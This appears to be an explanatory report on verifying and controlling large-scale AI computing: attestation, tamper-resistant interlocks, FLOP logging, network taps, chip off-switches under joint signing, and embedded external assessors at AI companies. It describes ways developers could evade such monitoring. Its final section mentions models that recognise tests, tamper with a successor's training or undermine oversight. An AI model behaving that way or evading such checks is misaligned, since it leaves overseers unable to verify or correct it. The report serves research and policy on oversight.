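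The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an earlier project by the same partners, who placed a finished model in a protected part of an Intel processor so that its owner could lease it to a customer without handing over the weights. The owner received reliable figures on how much the customer used the model, and could switch the model off. The system ran on ordinary processors, which limited its speed, and the partners warned that it still needed protection against some hardware attacks.

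Attestation makes a record hard to falsify, but as Petrie and Aarne point out, it doesn't stop a developer from running other software that produces no record. Even with better signatures, a verifier would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time. Scale was also a problem in April 2025, when Nvidia's early version of the technology worked on only one server at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips in many servers.

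### When the owner is the suspect

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere demonstrated physical attacks on trusted execution environments made by Intel and AMD. The findings also matter for Nvidia's chips, whose attestation relies on protection from the server's main processor. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes Ars Technica as reporting that cloud services, finance and defence contractors depend on such products.

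SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both regard attacks that require physical access as outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel (2025) said that the latest research did not change its position. Some of their customers expect more protection than this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* cites a digital asset custodian that describes such hardware as "tamper-proof against physical access".

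The chip makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing, the main market for these products. A bank that rents a server wants protection from other customers and from hackers who get into the operating system, and it can usually assume that the cloud company won't take the server apart. A regulator can't make that assumption about a developer that owns its data centre, because the developer may have a strong reason to cheat and can work on the machines unsupervised for as long as it likes.

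This makes attestation more useful in some settings than in others. If an independent cloud company owns the servers, the developer would need its help to tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne think that even owner-held hardware may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For verification between rival states, they would want additional evidence, such as seals, separate sensors and intelligence reports.

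### Hardware built for verification

Petrie and Aarne propose a device designed for this purpose from the start, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned their report. The design has a small "guarantee processor" that checks whether an AI chip follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the chip from tampering.

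The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the chip it monitors. Its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets, and outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen devices. Confidential data would stay inside the enclosure, and the processor would issue only a signed certificate that the rule had been met. It would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them. To guard against a corrupt manufacturer, each device could contain three processors from different suppliers. All three would run the same check, and the majority result would be used.

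A processor that merely sits beside the AI chip depends on what the chip reports to it. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an "interlock", a component that all data must pass through to enter or leave the chip. This lets the interlock treat the chip as a black box. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which lets the guarantee processor identify the chips that are working together. The guarantee processor would check the chip's calculations by redoing a small random share of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's successor to the H100.

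An interlock placed where it can see more of a chip's activity needs more computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to and from its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its traffic with neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting its traffic with the wider network 0.5%. They favour putting the interlock on the network card, which handles traffic with the wider network. Another manufacturer can replace this card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already fits its own. But a network card isn't on the path between chips in the same server, so it would have to read their memory separately, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

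The enclosure raises more practical problems. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Chips also fail, and a technician can't open a sealed box to repair them without destroying the evidence that nobody has tampered with it. One answer is to seal many chips together and include spares. This makes the enclosure easier to build, but an attacker who got in would reach every chip at once.

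### Counting FLOP across many chips

A FlexHEG could enforce many kinds of rule, including a limit on training compute, which Petrie and Aarne work out in detail. They imagine a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve customers and 20% to train a model, while actually using all of it for a single training run. The developer might also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones. A verifier who relied on the developer's description would miss both deceptions.

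Each interlock can count the operations of its own chip. Adding the counts is harder because chips in a training run constantly pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would add its 1,000 to A's 2,000 and report 3,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000 operations.

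The solution is to keep a separate entry for every chip. At the start, the operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, so that no earlier results remain. Each interlock then gives itself a new identity and sets its count to zero. Whenever it sends data, it attaches its whole log. When chip A receives data from chip B, its interlock updates the entry for every chip j:

L_A(j) = max( L_A(j), L_B(j) )

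L_A(j) is the number of operations by chip j that appears in A's log. Taking the higher figure, instead of adding the two, prevents double counting. The total behind any result is the sum of the entries in the log of the chip that produced it. With a further 500 operations by A at the end, the example looks like this:

| Event | A's log | B's log | Correct total | Total with a single counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
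| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |

Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that chips typically send one another. Most other rules would need a fuller record of the calculations performed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a record would grow by a gigabyte every second for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

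A developer could try to evade the count by stopping a run just below the limit, saving the weights and loading them into a new run as if they were ordinary data. The interlocks would therefore log a hash of everything that enters the cluster from outside, and an auditor could later confirm that a hash belonged to, say, a collection of books. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that had existed for some time. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ FLOP and its output had to wait three months before re-entering the cluster, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

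The total doesn't quite match the legal definition of training compute. It includes all the work that could have influenced a result, but it can miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as synthetic text the developer generates and discards. The European Commission's guidelines count that discarded text. The method also depends on each interlock correctly counting its own chip's work. Existing chips have performance counters that could do this, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because chip makers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

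### Watching the cables instead of the chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. Publishing the design wouldn't be enough, because the factory might not follow it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding or moving any components, in a way that is almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

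Cankaya's system leaves the AI chips alone and monitors the cables around them. The prover groups its servers into units, each cut off from the outside world except through monitored links. For a model in everyday use, a unit might contain a few hundred chips. The evidence then passes through these stages:

1. A network tap on each link copies the traffic and hashes it in batches. The tap has no software and can't interpret what it copies.
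2. The hashes go to the verifier, who receives nothing else. They serve as cryptographic commitments to the traffic.
3. The prover stores the traffic itself and keeps a list of what each part contains, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
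5. Those computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, run the same work again and check whether it followed the rules. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

If the prover can't produce the traffic behind a chosen hash, it fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault.

Re-running the work faces the same rounding problem as proofs of training. Peigné and colleagues would force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Cankaya would instead have the prover record the chip model, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests the AI model handled together. A separate program can then reproduce the rounding, as Cankaya has demonstrated for a language model with 4 billion parameters. That program was not built for speed, so a larger system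 would need a faster version.

Network taps are themselves an established technology. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use them to meet legal requirements, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and time-stamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### Why the two sides don't need to trust the same chip

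Suppose China wants to check an American data centre. China supplies the tap, so it can trust the hashes. The Americans have no reason to trust a Chinese tap, which might be built to send out stolen model weights disguised as hashes. But they can use their own copy of the traffic to work out which hashes a properly working tap would send. A fibre splitter divides the tap's outgoing light so that both countries receive the same message, and the Americans can compare it with their own calculation.

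The splitter is one of the few parts that both sides have to trust. In its simplest form, it is two strands of glass fused together, with no electronics that could hide a malicious function. Either side can inspect it under a microscope or take one away for testing.

A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing of its signals or in small variations in the light. The Americans would therefore receive each message on their own equipment and resend it as a fresh signal. Another splitter would return a copy to the Chinese device, which could confirm that the Americans had passed on the message unchanged.

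The sealed computers work on the same principle. Each country would trust at least one small cluster, and a third party would trust another, all from different suppliers. All the clusters would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the room unless they agreed. A cluster may need fast commercial chips that its own side doesn't fully trust, so a simpler computer would give those chips the work without revealing the prover's claimed answer, which prevents them from faking a match. A cluster could still be rigged to leak one bit of secret information by disagreeing, so the two countries would have to set a limit on unexplained faults.

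The arrangement shifts much of the security work from designing chips to guarding buildings. For example, the owner could try to bypass the taps by sending data by radio or along power lines. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to reduce such hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. The sealed room needs stricter protection, because it handles the developer's secrets on computers that a rival government controls, but it might hold only three racks of equipment.

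Training is harder to monitor than everyday use because the chips in a training run exchange so much data. Either a unit would have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster connections. In a discussion of the paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with everyday use and relying on audits of finished models until verification of training is ready. This makes the system much less useful in the near term for a rule about training compute.

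The taps also provide no evidence about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. A reader of another version of the paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that both sides would at least need a trustworthy way to track chips. Cankaya agreed and called this an important problem that politics is more likely than technology to solve.

### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

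No hardware is likely to withstand every attack by a determined state. In April 2025, only four security devices on sale held the top level of the main US certification for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

Ansari argues that how well hardware must resist tampering depends on who might tamper with it, so oversight doesn't require tamper-proof hardware. Companies that want to avoid a reporting rule would mostly try to change the software, which signed firmware can make difficult. Better-funded groups might attack individual chips. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on almost any single chip, but doing so to thousands would be impractical. To deter companies and other private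 groups, the protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying. For states, tampering has to leave traces that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on inspections and records to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

Cankaya makes a related argument from cryptography. A party that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it has to keep its cheating secret, so it is deterred if:

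p × C > G

Here p is the chance of detection, C is the loss from being caught and G is the expected gain. If a state would lose 20 times its expected gain by being caught, a detection chance of just over 5% would be enough to deter it.

Cheating on a large scale also gives inspectors many chances to detect it, as with random checks of training steps. Even if inspectors had only an independent 1% chance of noticing each altered chip, they would have a 95% chance of catching a state that altered 300. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that although some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, it would be hard to defeat seals across much of a data centre unnoticed. Cankaya would add cameras, sensors or vetted guards with a mix of backgrounds.

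The argument is weaker when one act of tampering affects many chips. Ansari regards sabotage during design or manufacture as the most serious threat from states, because one hidden flaw could affect an entire production run. Cankaya acknowledges that a cheater can also practise on copies of the equipment until an attack works reliably.

Evidence of tampering is also of little use against a government that no longer cares about being caught. It could leave the agreement openly, break the seals and keep using the chips. Preventing this would require an enclosure that disables the chip as soon as someone opens it. Such an enclosure is harder to build and gives whoever controls the mechanism much more power. Even a government that stays in the agreement might dismiss a broken seal as an accident, so the parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate broken seals.

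### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about it or enforce rules through it, and rated each on a four-point scale. Some have more than one rating because a basic version exists while a secure one doesn't.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
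| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Attestation based on today's commercial chips, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counting on the chip, FlexHEG, proofs of training, attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic control of training runs |

The methods available now work best when the owner cooperates. Ansari cites a study by Heim and colleagues in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested its accuracy when a developer disguises training as something else. Weather simulations and other scientific work can also look similar to training, and nobody has published the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

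Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for an international treaty are the least mature. Physical inspection is the clearest exception among the methods available now, but it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The scale also puts secure attestation and on-chip FLOP counting equally far off, although attestation already has commercial products to build on.

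Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that hardware built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four years to become widespread enough. If chip makers began at the start of 2027, the process would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, by estimating how long older chips remain useful for frontier work. They think an independent programme costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a version for existing chips in two to four years, but only if it proves easy to install. Ansari also warns against delay, because governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them.

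Network taps, which aren't on Ansari's list, could arrive sooner because they need no new AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, specifies a device that hashes traffic and removes hidden signals. It estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Another post by Cankaya, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes growing interest in small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

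Work published in 2026 consists mainly of designs and tests of individual components. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments on wiping a computer's memory in a way that a verifier can check, which would help show that no hidden model remains. It is also studying whether engineers can split the light in the fastest data-centre cables without weakening the signal too much. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* still listed cryptographic commitments to network traffic among seven open problems.

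## How could several parties jointly control large-scale AI computing?

A chip that can sign a record of its own work can also check someone else's signature, so engineers could build AI chips that run only while an outside party keeps approving them. Whoever gave that approval would have great power over AI companies, and perhaps over whole countries, so some researchers want to divide that power among several parties that don't trust one another.

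Much of the argument for dividing control of AI computing comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he feared that a single body in charge of advanced AI would become "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He thought many people might accept their own government in that role but would feel differently about a major government picked at random. He also gave the usual case for a single body, which is that countries and companies would have less reason to race one another and somebody could press a kill switch in an emergency.

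He also doubted that the balance of power would be stable if many parties each controlled their own powerful AI. The balance stays the same if everyone's systems improve at the same exponential rate. But if progress keeps accelerating, or somebody makes a sudden breakthrough, a small lead could grow until one party dominates the rest. Joint control of computing would provide a way to slow AI development without putting any one party in charge of doing so.

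### The "soft pause"

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considered what regulation he would support if dangerous AI might be only five years away. His first choice was to make people and companies legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

Under his plan, new industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no links to the military. If any of them declined to sign, the hardware would stop at the end of the week.

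The signatures would work on every device or on none, so the three bodies couldn't keep one company's chips running while stopping a rival's. They might still give the signatures privately to a favoured company. To prevent this, the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record.

Buterin argues that the ability to pause would put little burden on developers until somebody used it. He also expects it to stay useful longer than rules based on the cost of training, because new methods keep lowering that cost while AI of every kind still needs computing power. Consumer devices would be exempt, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that in March 2026 Buterin still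 preferred this approach to US Senator Bernie Sanders’ demand for a halt to AI data centres.

The cost would be low only until the pause began. Cutting computing by 99% would also shut down most of the AI services that hospitals, banks and other businesses depended on, because with signatures that covered every device, the signers couldn't exempt the useful ones. The more the economy relied on AI, the harder it would be for the signers to refuse to sign.

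A chip could slow down instead of stopping completely when its authorisation expires. Ansari cites a RAND proposal in which chips would then run at 1% of their normal performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already switches processor features on and off.

Signatures that work on every device also create a technical problem, because a chip must distinguish this week's signatures from last week's. It would need either a clock that its owner can't turn back or a permanent record of the signatures it has already used.

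### An off-switch inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gets round this problem by making each chip request a fresh signature. The design spreads thousands of tiny "security blocks" across an AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as part of the circuit that adds numbers, and works like this:

1. The block generates a random number of 128 binary digits and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
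2. The authoriser signs that number with its private key and sends the signature back. This is the chip authorisation.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its "usage allowance".
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the function that the block controls stops working.

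The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip is switched on, so restarting it doesn't help. If each authorisation covers a day's work, a chip that receives no more stops within a day. The authoriser doesn't need to send a shutdown command, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old authorisation. Even if a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block requested two authorisations a day for five years, the chance that a new number matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

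Having many blocks also makes physical attacks harder. An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, but here the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up very little space:

9,000 logic gates × 4 transistors ≈ 40,000 transistors per block

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

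400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 = 0.5%

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors too few for a block that also needs protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks four times as large would take up only 2% of the chip. The bigger obstacles are the years needed to design and make new chips, the need for cooperation from the companies that design them, and the risk that a faulty block stops a chip its owner is entitled to use.

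Unlike the soft pause, this design ties each authorisation to a single block on a single chip. This helps counter theft and smuggling, because the authoriser can cut off missing chips and leave the rest running. The authoriser can also favour one company over another, which Buterin wanted to rule out.

### How many signatures should a chip need?

Petrie doesn't say who should authorise the chips, but suggests that several parties control the key together. The number of signatures required affects which mistakes the parties are likely to make.

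Suppose there are three signers. When the chips ought to stop, each signer wrongly approves 10% of the time. When the chips ought to run, each wrongly refuses 10% of the time. If the signers make these mistakes independently and all three must sign, the chances are:

wrongful approval = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

wrongful blocking = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

If any two signatures are enough, a wrong result of either kind requires mistakes by at least two signers:

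(3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 2.8%

A single signer would make each kind of mistake 10% of the time, so two-of-three reduces both. Three-of-three makes sense only if a missed pause would be far worse than an unnecessary one.

Requiring signatures every week makes wrongful blocking more of a problem. Suppose each of three signers independently refuses wrongly in 1% of weeks. The chance of at least one unnecessary stop in a year would be 79% if all three had to sign, but about 1.5% if two signatures were enough.

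These figures assume that the signers decide independently, which is a strong assumption for governments and international bodies. The signers might rely on the same faulty intelligence report, listen to the same companies or depend on the same powerful ally. In an emergency, they would all face the economic cost of stopping the chips. To see how much this matters, suppose that half the time the three signers act as one, with a 10% chance of being wrong, and otherwise decide independently.

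| Signatures needed | Wrongful approval, independent signers | Wrongful blocking, independent signers | Wrongful approval, shared pressure | Wrongful blocking, shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one signer exists | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% | 5.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |

Shared pressure makes wrongful approval about 50 times as likely under a three-of-three rule. Adding signers who face the same pressure could never bring the chance below 5%, so it matters more to choose signers with different interests. Buterin's condition that one body have no military links would help, although that body might still get its budget from the same governments as the other two.

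### Deadlock, lost keys and silent signers

Ansari found no prototype of joint cryptographic control over training runs, and listed four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer doesn't respond, how to choose the signers, and how much delay their approval would add.

Giving every signer a veto risks deadlock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers FlexHEG devices whose rules expire after, say, three months. If all the signers had to approve the next version, any of them could threaten to let the world's AI chips lock unless the others made concessions. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips would have even more to gain from refusing.

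Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every signature to change the rules but only a majority to extend the existing ones. This prevents one signer from coercing the others by refusing an extension, although two out of three could still do so. It also allows some signers to cheat by agreeing to stricter rules and secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. Chips could report which version they are running, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome a veto, because AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major party.

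A signer might also fall silent because of a war, a cyberattack or a broken connection. The chips can't treat silence as approval, since an owner could then keep them running by unplugging a cable. Petrie suggests making each authorisation last for several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But longer authorisations also let the chips run for longer after the signers have decided to stop them.

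Anyone who stole the private key could keep authorising chips indefinitely, but if every copy were destroyed, the chips would be disabled for good. Keeping backups in several places guards against destruction but gives thieves more targets. Threshold signing eases this conflict by giving each party only a piece of the key. Enough parties can sign together without ever assembling the whole key. If any two of three pieces are enough to sign, a thief would need to steal two, and the parties could still sign after losing one. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, companies that safeguard cryptocurrency already use threshold signing.

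The joint signature can look like an ordinary one, so Petrie's blocks could check it without changes. But the blocks would need up to 10,000 signatures per chip at each renewal, so the parties would have to let software sign for them. An attacker who took over that software at two of the three parties could get valid signatures without stealing any keys.

Petrie wires the public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can swap it. This also means that nobody can replace a stolen key or an algorithm that turns out to be weak. The main design uses an elliptic-curve signature method, which quantum computers might one day break, so Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip, including some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with no cryptography at all. One block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret binary digits and require 50 of them each month. After five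 years, an attacker who had recorded every answer would know up to half of the digits, but would still need about a year of guessing to defeat a single block.

Changing the signers is easier than changing the key. With threshold signing, the current holders can divide the same key into new pieces for a new group, so the chips don't need to change. However, the old holders must destroy their pieces, and nobody can be certain that they have.

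### Who appoints the signers?

Buterin doesn't say which international bodies should sign. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because a majority might otherwise turn against one of them, for example by slowing a type of chip used mainly in that country. Smaller states could share a veto as a bloc. A larger group is harder to abuse but slower to act, and if every member has a veto, the one least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be.

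For simpler kill switches, too, it is "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified, according to Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, cite as a precedent the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. Engineers can define conditions such as a pressure limit in advance, but governments haven't agreed on equivalent conditions for AI.

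The signers could also use their power for other purposes, such as winning a trade dispute. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown for this reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a member's nuclear plants remotely.

One safeguard is to let the chips run with a signature from any one of several major states. As Aarne and Petrie explain, all of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This is the one-of-three rule in the table, which rarely blocks wrongly but often approves wrongly. It protects owners well against abuse but is poorly suited to emergency shutdowns, because a single state could keep every chip running. Buterin's three-of-three rule has the opposite tradeoff, and no quorum can minimize both kinds of error.

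Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips should allow small computations whatever the signers decide, and compare this to a bill of rights. This guarantee would limit the damage from abuse or deadlock, but they think it would be too difficult for early versions.

### Chips outside the system

Neither Buterin's plan nor Petrie's would control chips that companies already own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch couldn't trace 4.5 million of them to a named company.

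New chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from a certain date, the share of computing power under joint control after t months would be:

share = 1 − 1 / 2^(t/10)

The share would reach 90% after 33 months and 99% after 66, assuming that the old chips all kept working. Companies would probably retire many of them, which would shorten these times, but slower growth would lengthen them. Chip makers would also need several years beforehand to develop the off-switch. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. Dangerous AI might therefore need much less computing by the time signers could cut computing by 99%.

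During a pause, the old chips would become very valuable. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes new methods for training one model on chips of different types, so owners could pool whatever they had. For chips without built-in security, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on moving them into monitored buildings, where the operator can cut the power to all of them at once. This requires no cryptography but depends on the host government's cooperation.

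Armed forces are another likely gap. Buterin considers them the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. With signatures that cover every device, a government couldn't exempt military chips that contain the lock, but it could still order chips without one. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that a gradual return to unrestricted chips would give other states time to react. That protection would weaken if China or the United States built such a supply chain.

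Coinlive reports that one critic called the soft pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult to some extent.

### When joint control becomes licensing

A single ministry could hold the private key to these chips as easily as three international bodies could, which would make the chips a tool of central control. With Petrie's design, the ministry could decide which companies may use their chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved tasks, which would amount to a government licence for each model.

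Such a system would be stricter than ordinary licensing. After revoking a licence, a regulator still has to catch any company that keeps operating and take it to court. With an off-switch, the regulator would only have to stop signing. The company's chips would then go idle, and the company would be the one that had to go to court.

Some proposals already combine the two. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements. Four include kill switches, and three of those also require an authority's approval before training. Central control is attracting interest within countries too. A proposed US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

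Outsiders would therefore need to know who holds the keys. Threshold signing makes this harder, because a signature made by three bodies can look exactly like one made by a single ministry. Chip makers could instead hardwire a separate public key for each signer and let inspectors examine the design to see how many signatures a chip needs. Inspectors would still have to find out whether one government controlled all the signers.

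## How do independent auditors check what developers promise?

Outsiders want to know things about AI companies that chips and cables can't reveal, such as why a model misbehaved or whether managers acted on a warning. To find out, someone has to read internal documents, run experiments and talk to employees. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside researchers some of this access through embedded assessments, in which the researchers work at the company but another organisation employs them.

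Until then, outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do harm inside the company before it is released, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

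### What makes a promise checkable

An auditable commitment starts with a precise claim, such as a promise that a model will answer fewer than 5% of 500 named questions about biological weapons. The company also has to name someone to check the claim and give that person access to the model and the full test records. The checker must be free to publish a bad result, because otherwise the public can't tell whether the model passed or the company suppressed a failure. Failure also needs a consequence, such as a delayed release or a fine, or the company could fail the audit without changing anything.

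Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra works at METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that tests frontier models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a published test only because training taught it to do well on that test.

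In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI. Both pledges were fairly clear about access, but a company can't pass or fail a check of its "safety practices" until someone writes down what those practices should be. Several companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Agreements of this kind impose weak consequences on companies that break them. For example, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also dated September 2026, is only "morally binding".

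### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work under the new arrangement. According to Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

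OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower terms, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Six staff with internal tools and open conversation with employees | Material in preset categories |
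| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and approved employees | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information |
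| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own analysis software | Confidential information |

One advantage of the narrower terms is that some of the claims are more precise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, and OpenAI has turned each into a claim for Apollo to assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear example would disprove. METR has much wider access at Anthropic, but no comparable list of claims that evidence could disprove.

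Critics object mainly to the limits on assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers such conversations essential because employees can point out what an auditor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

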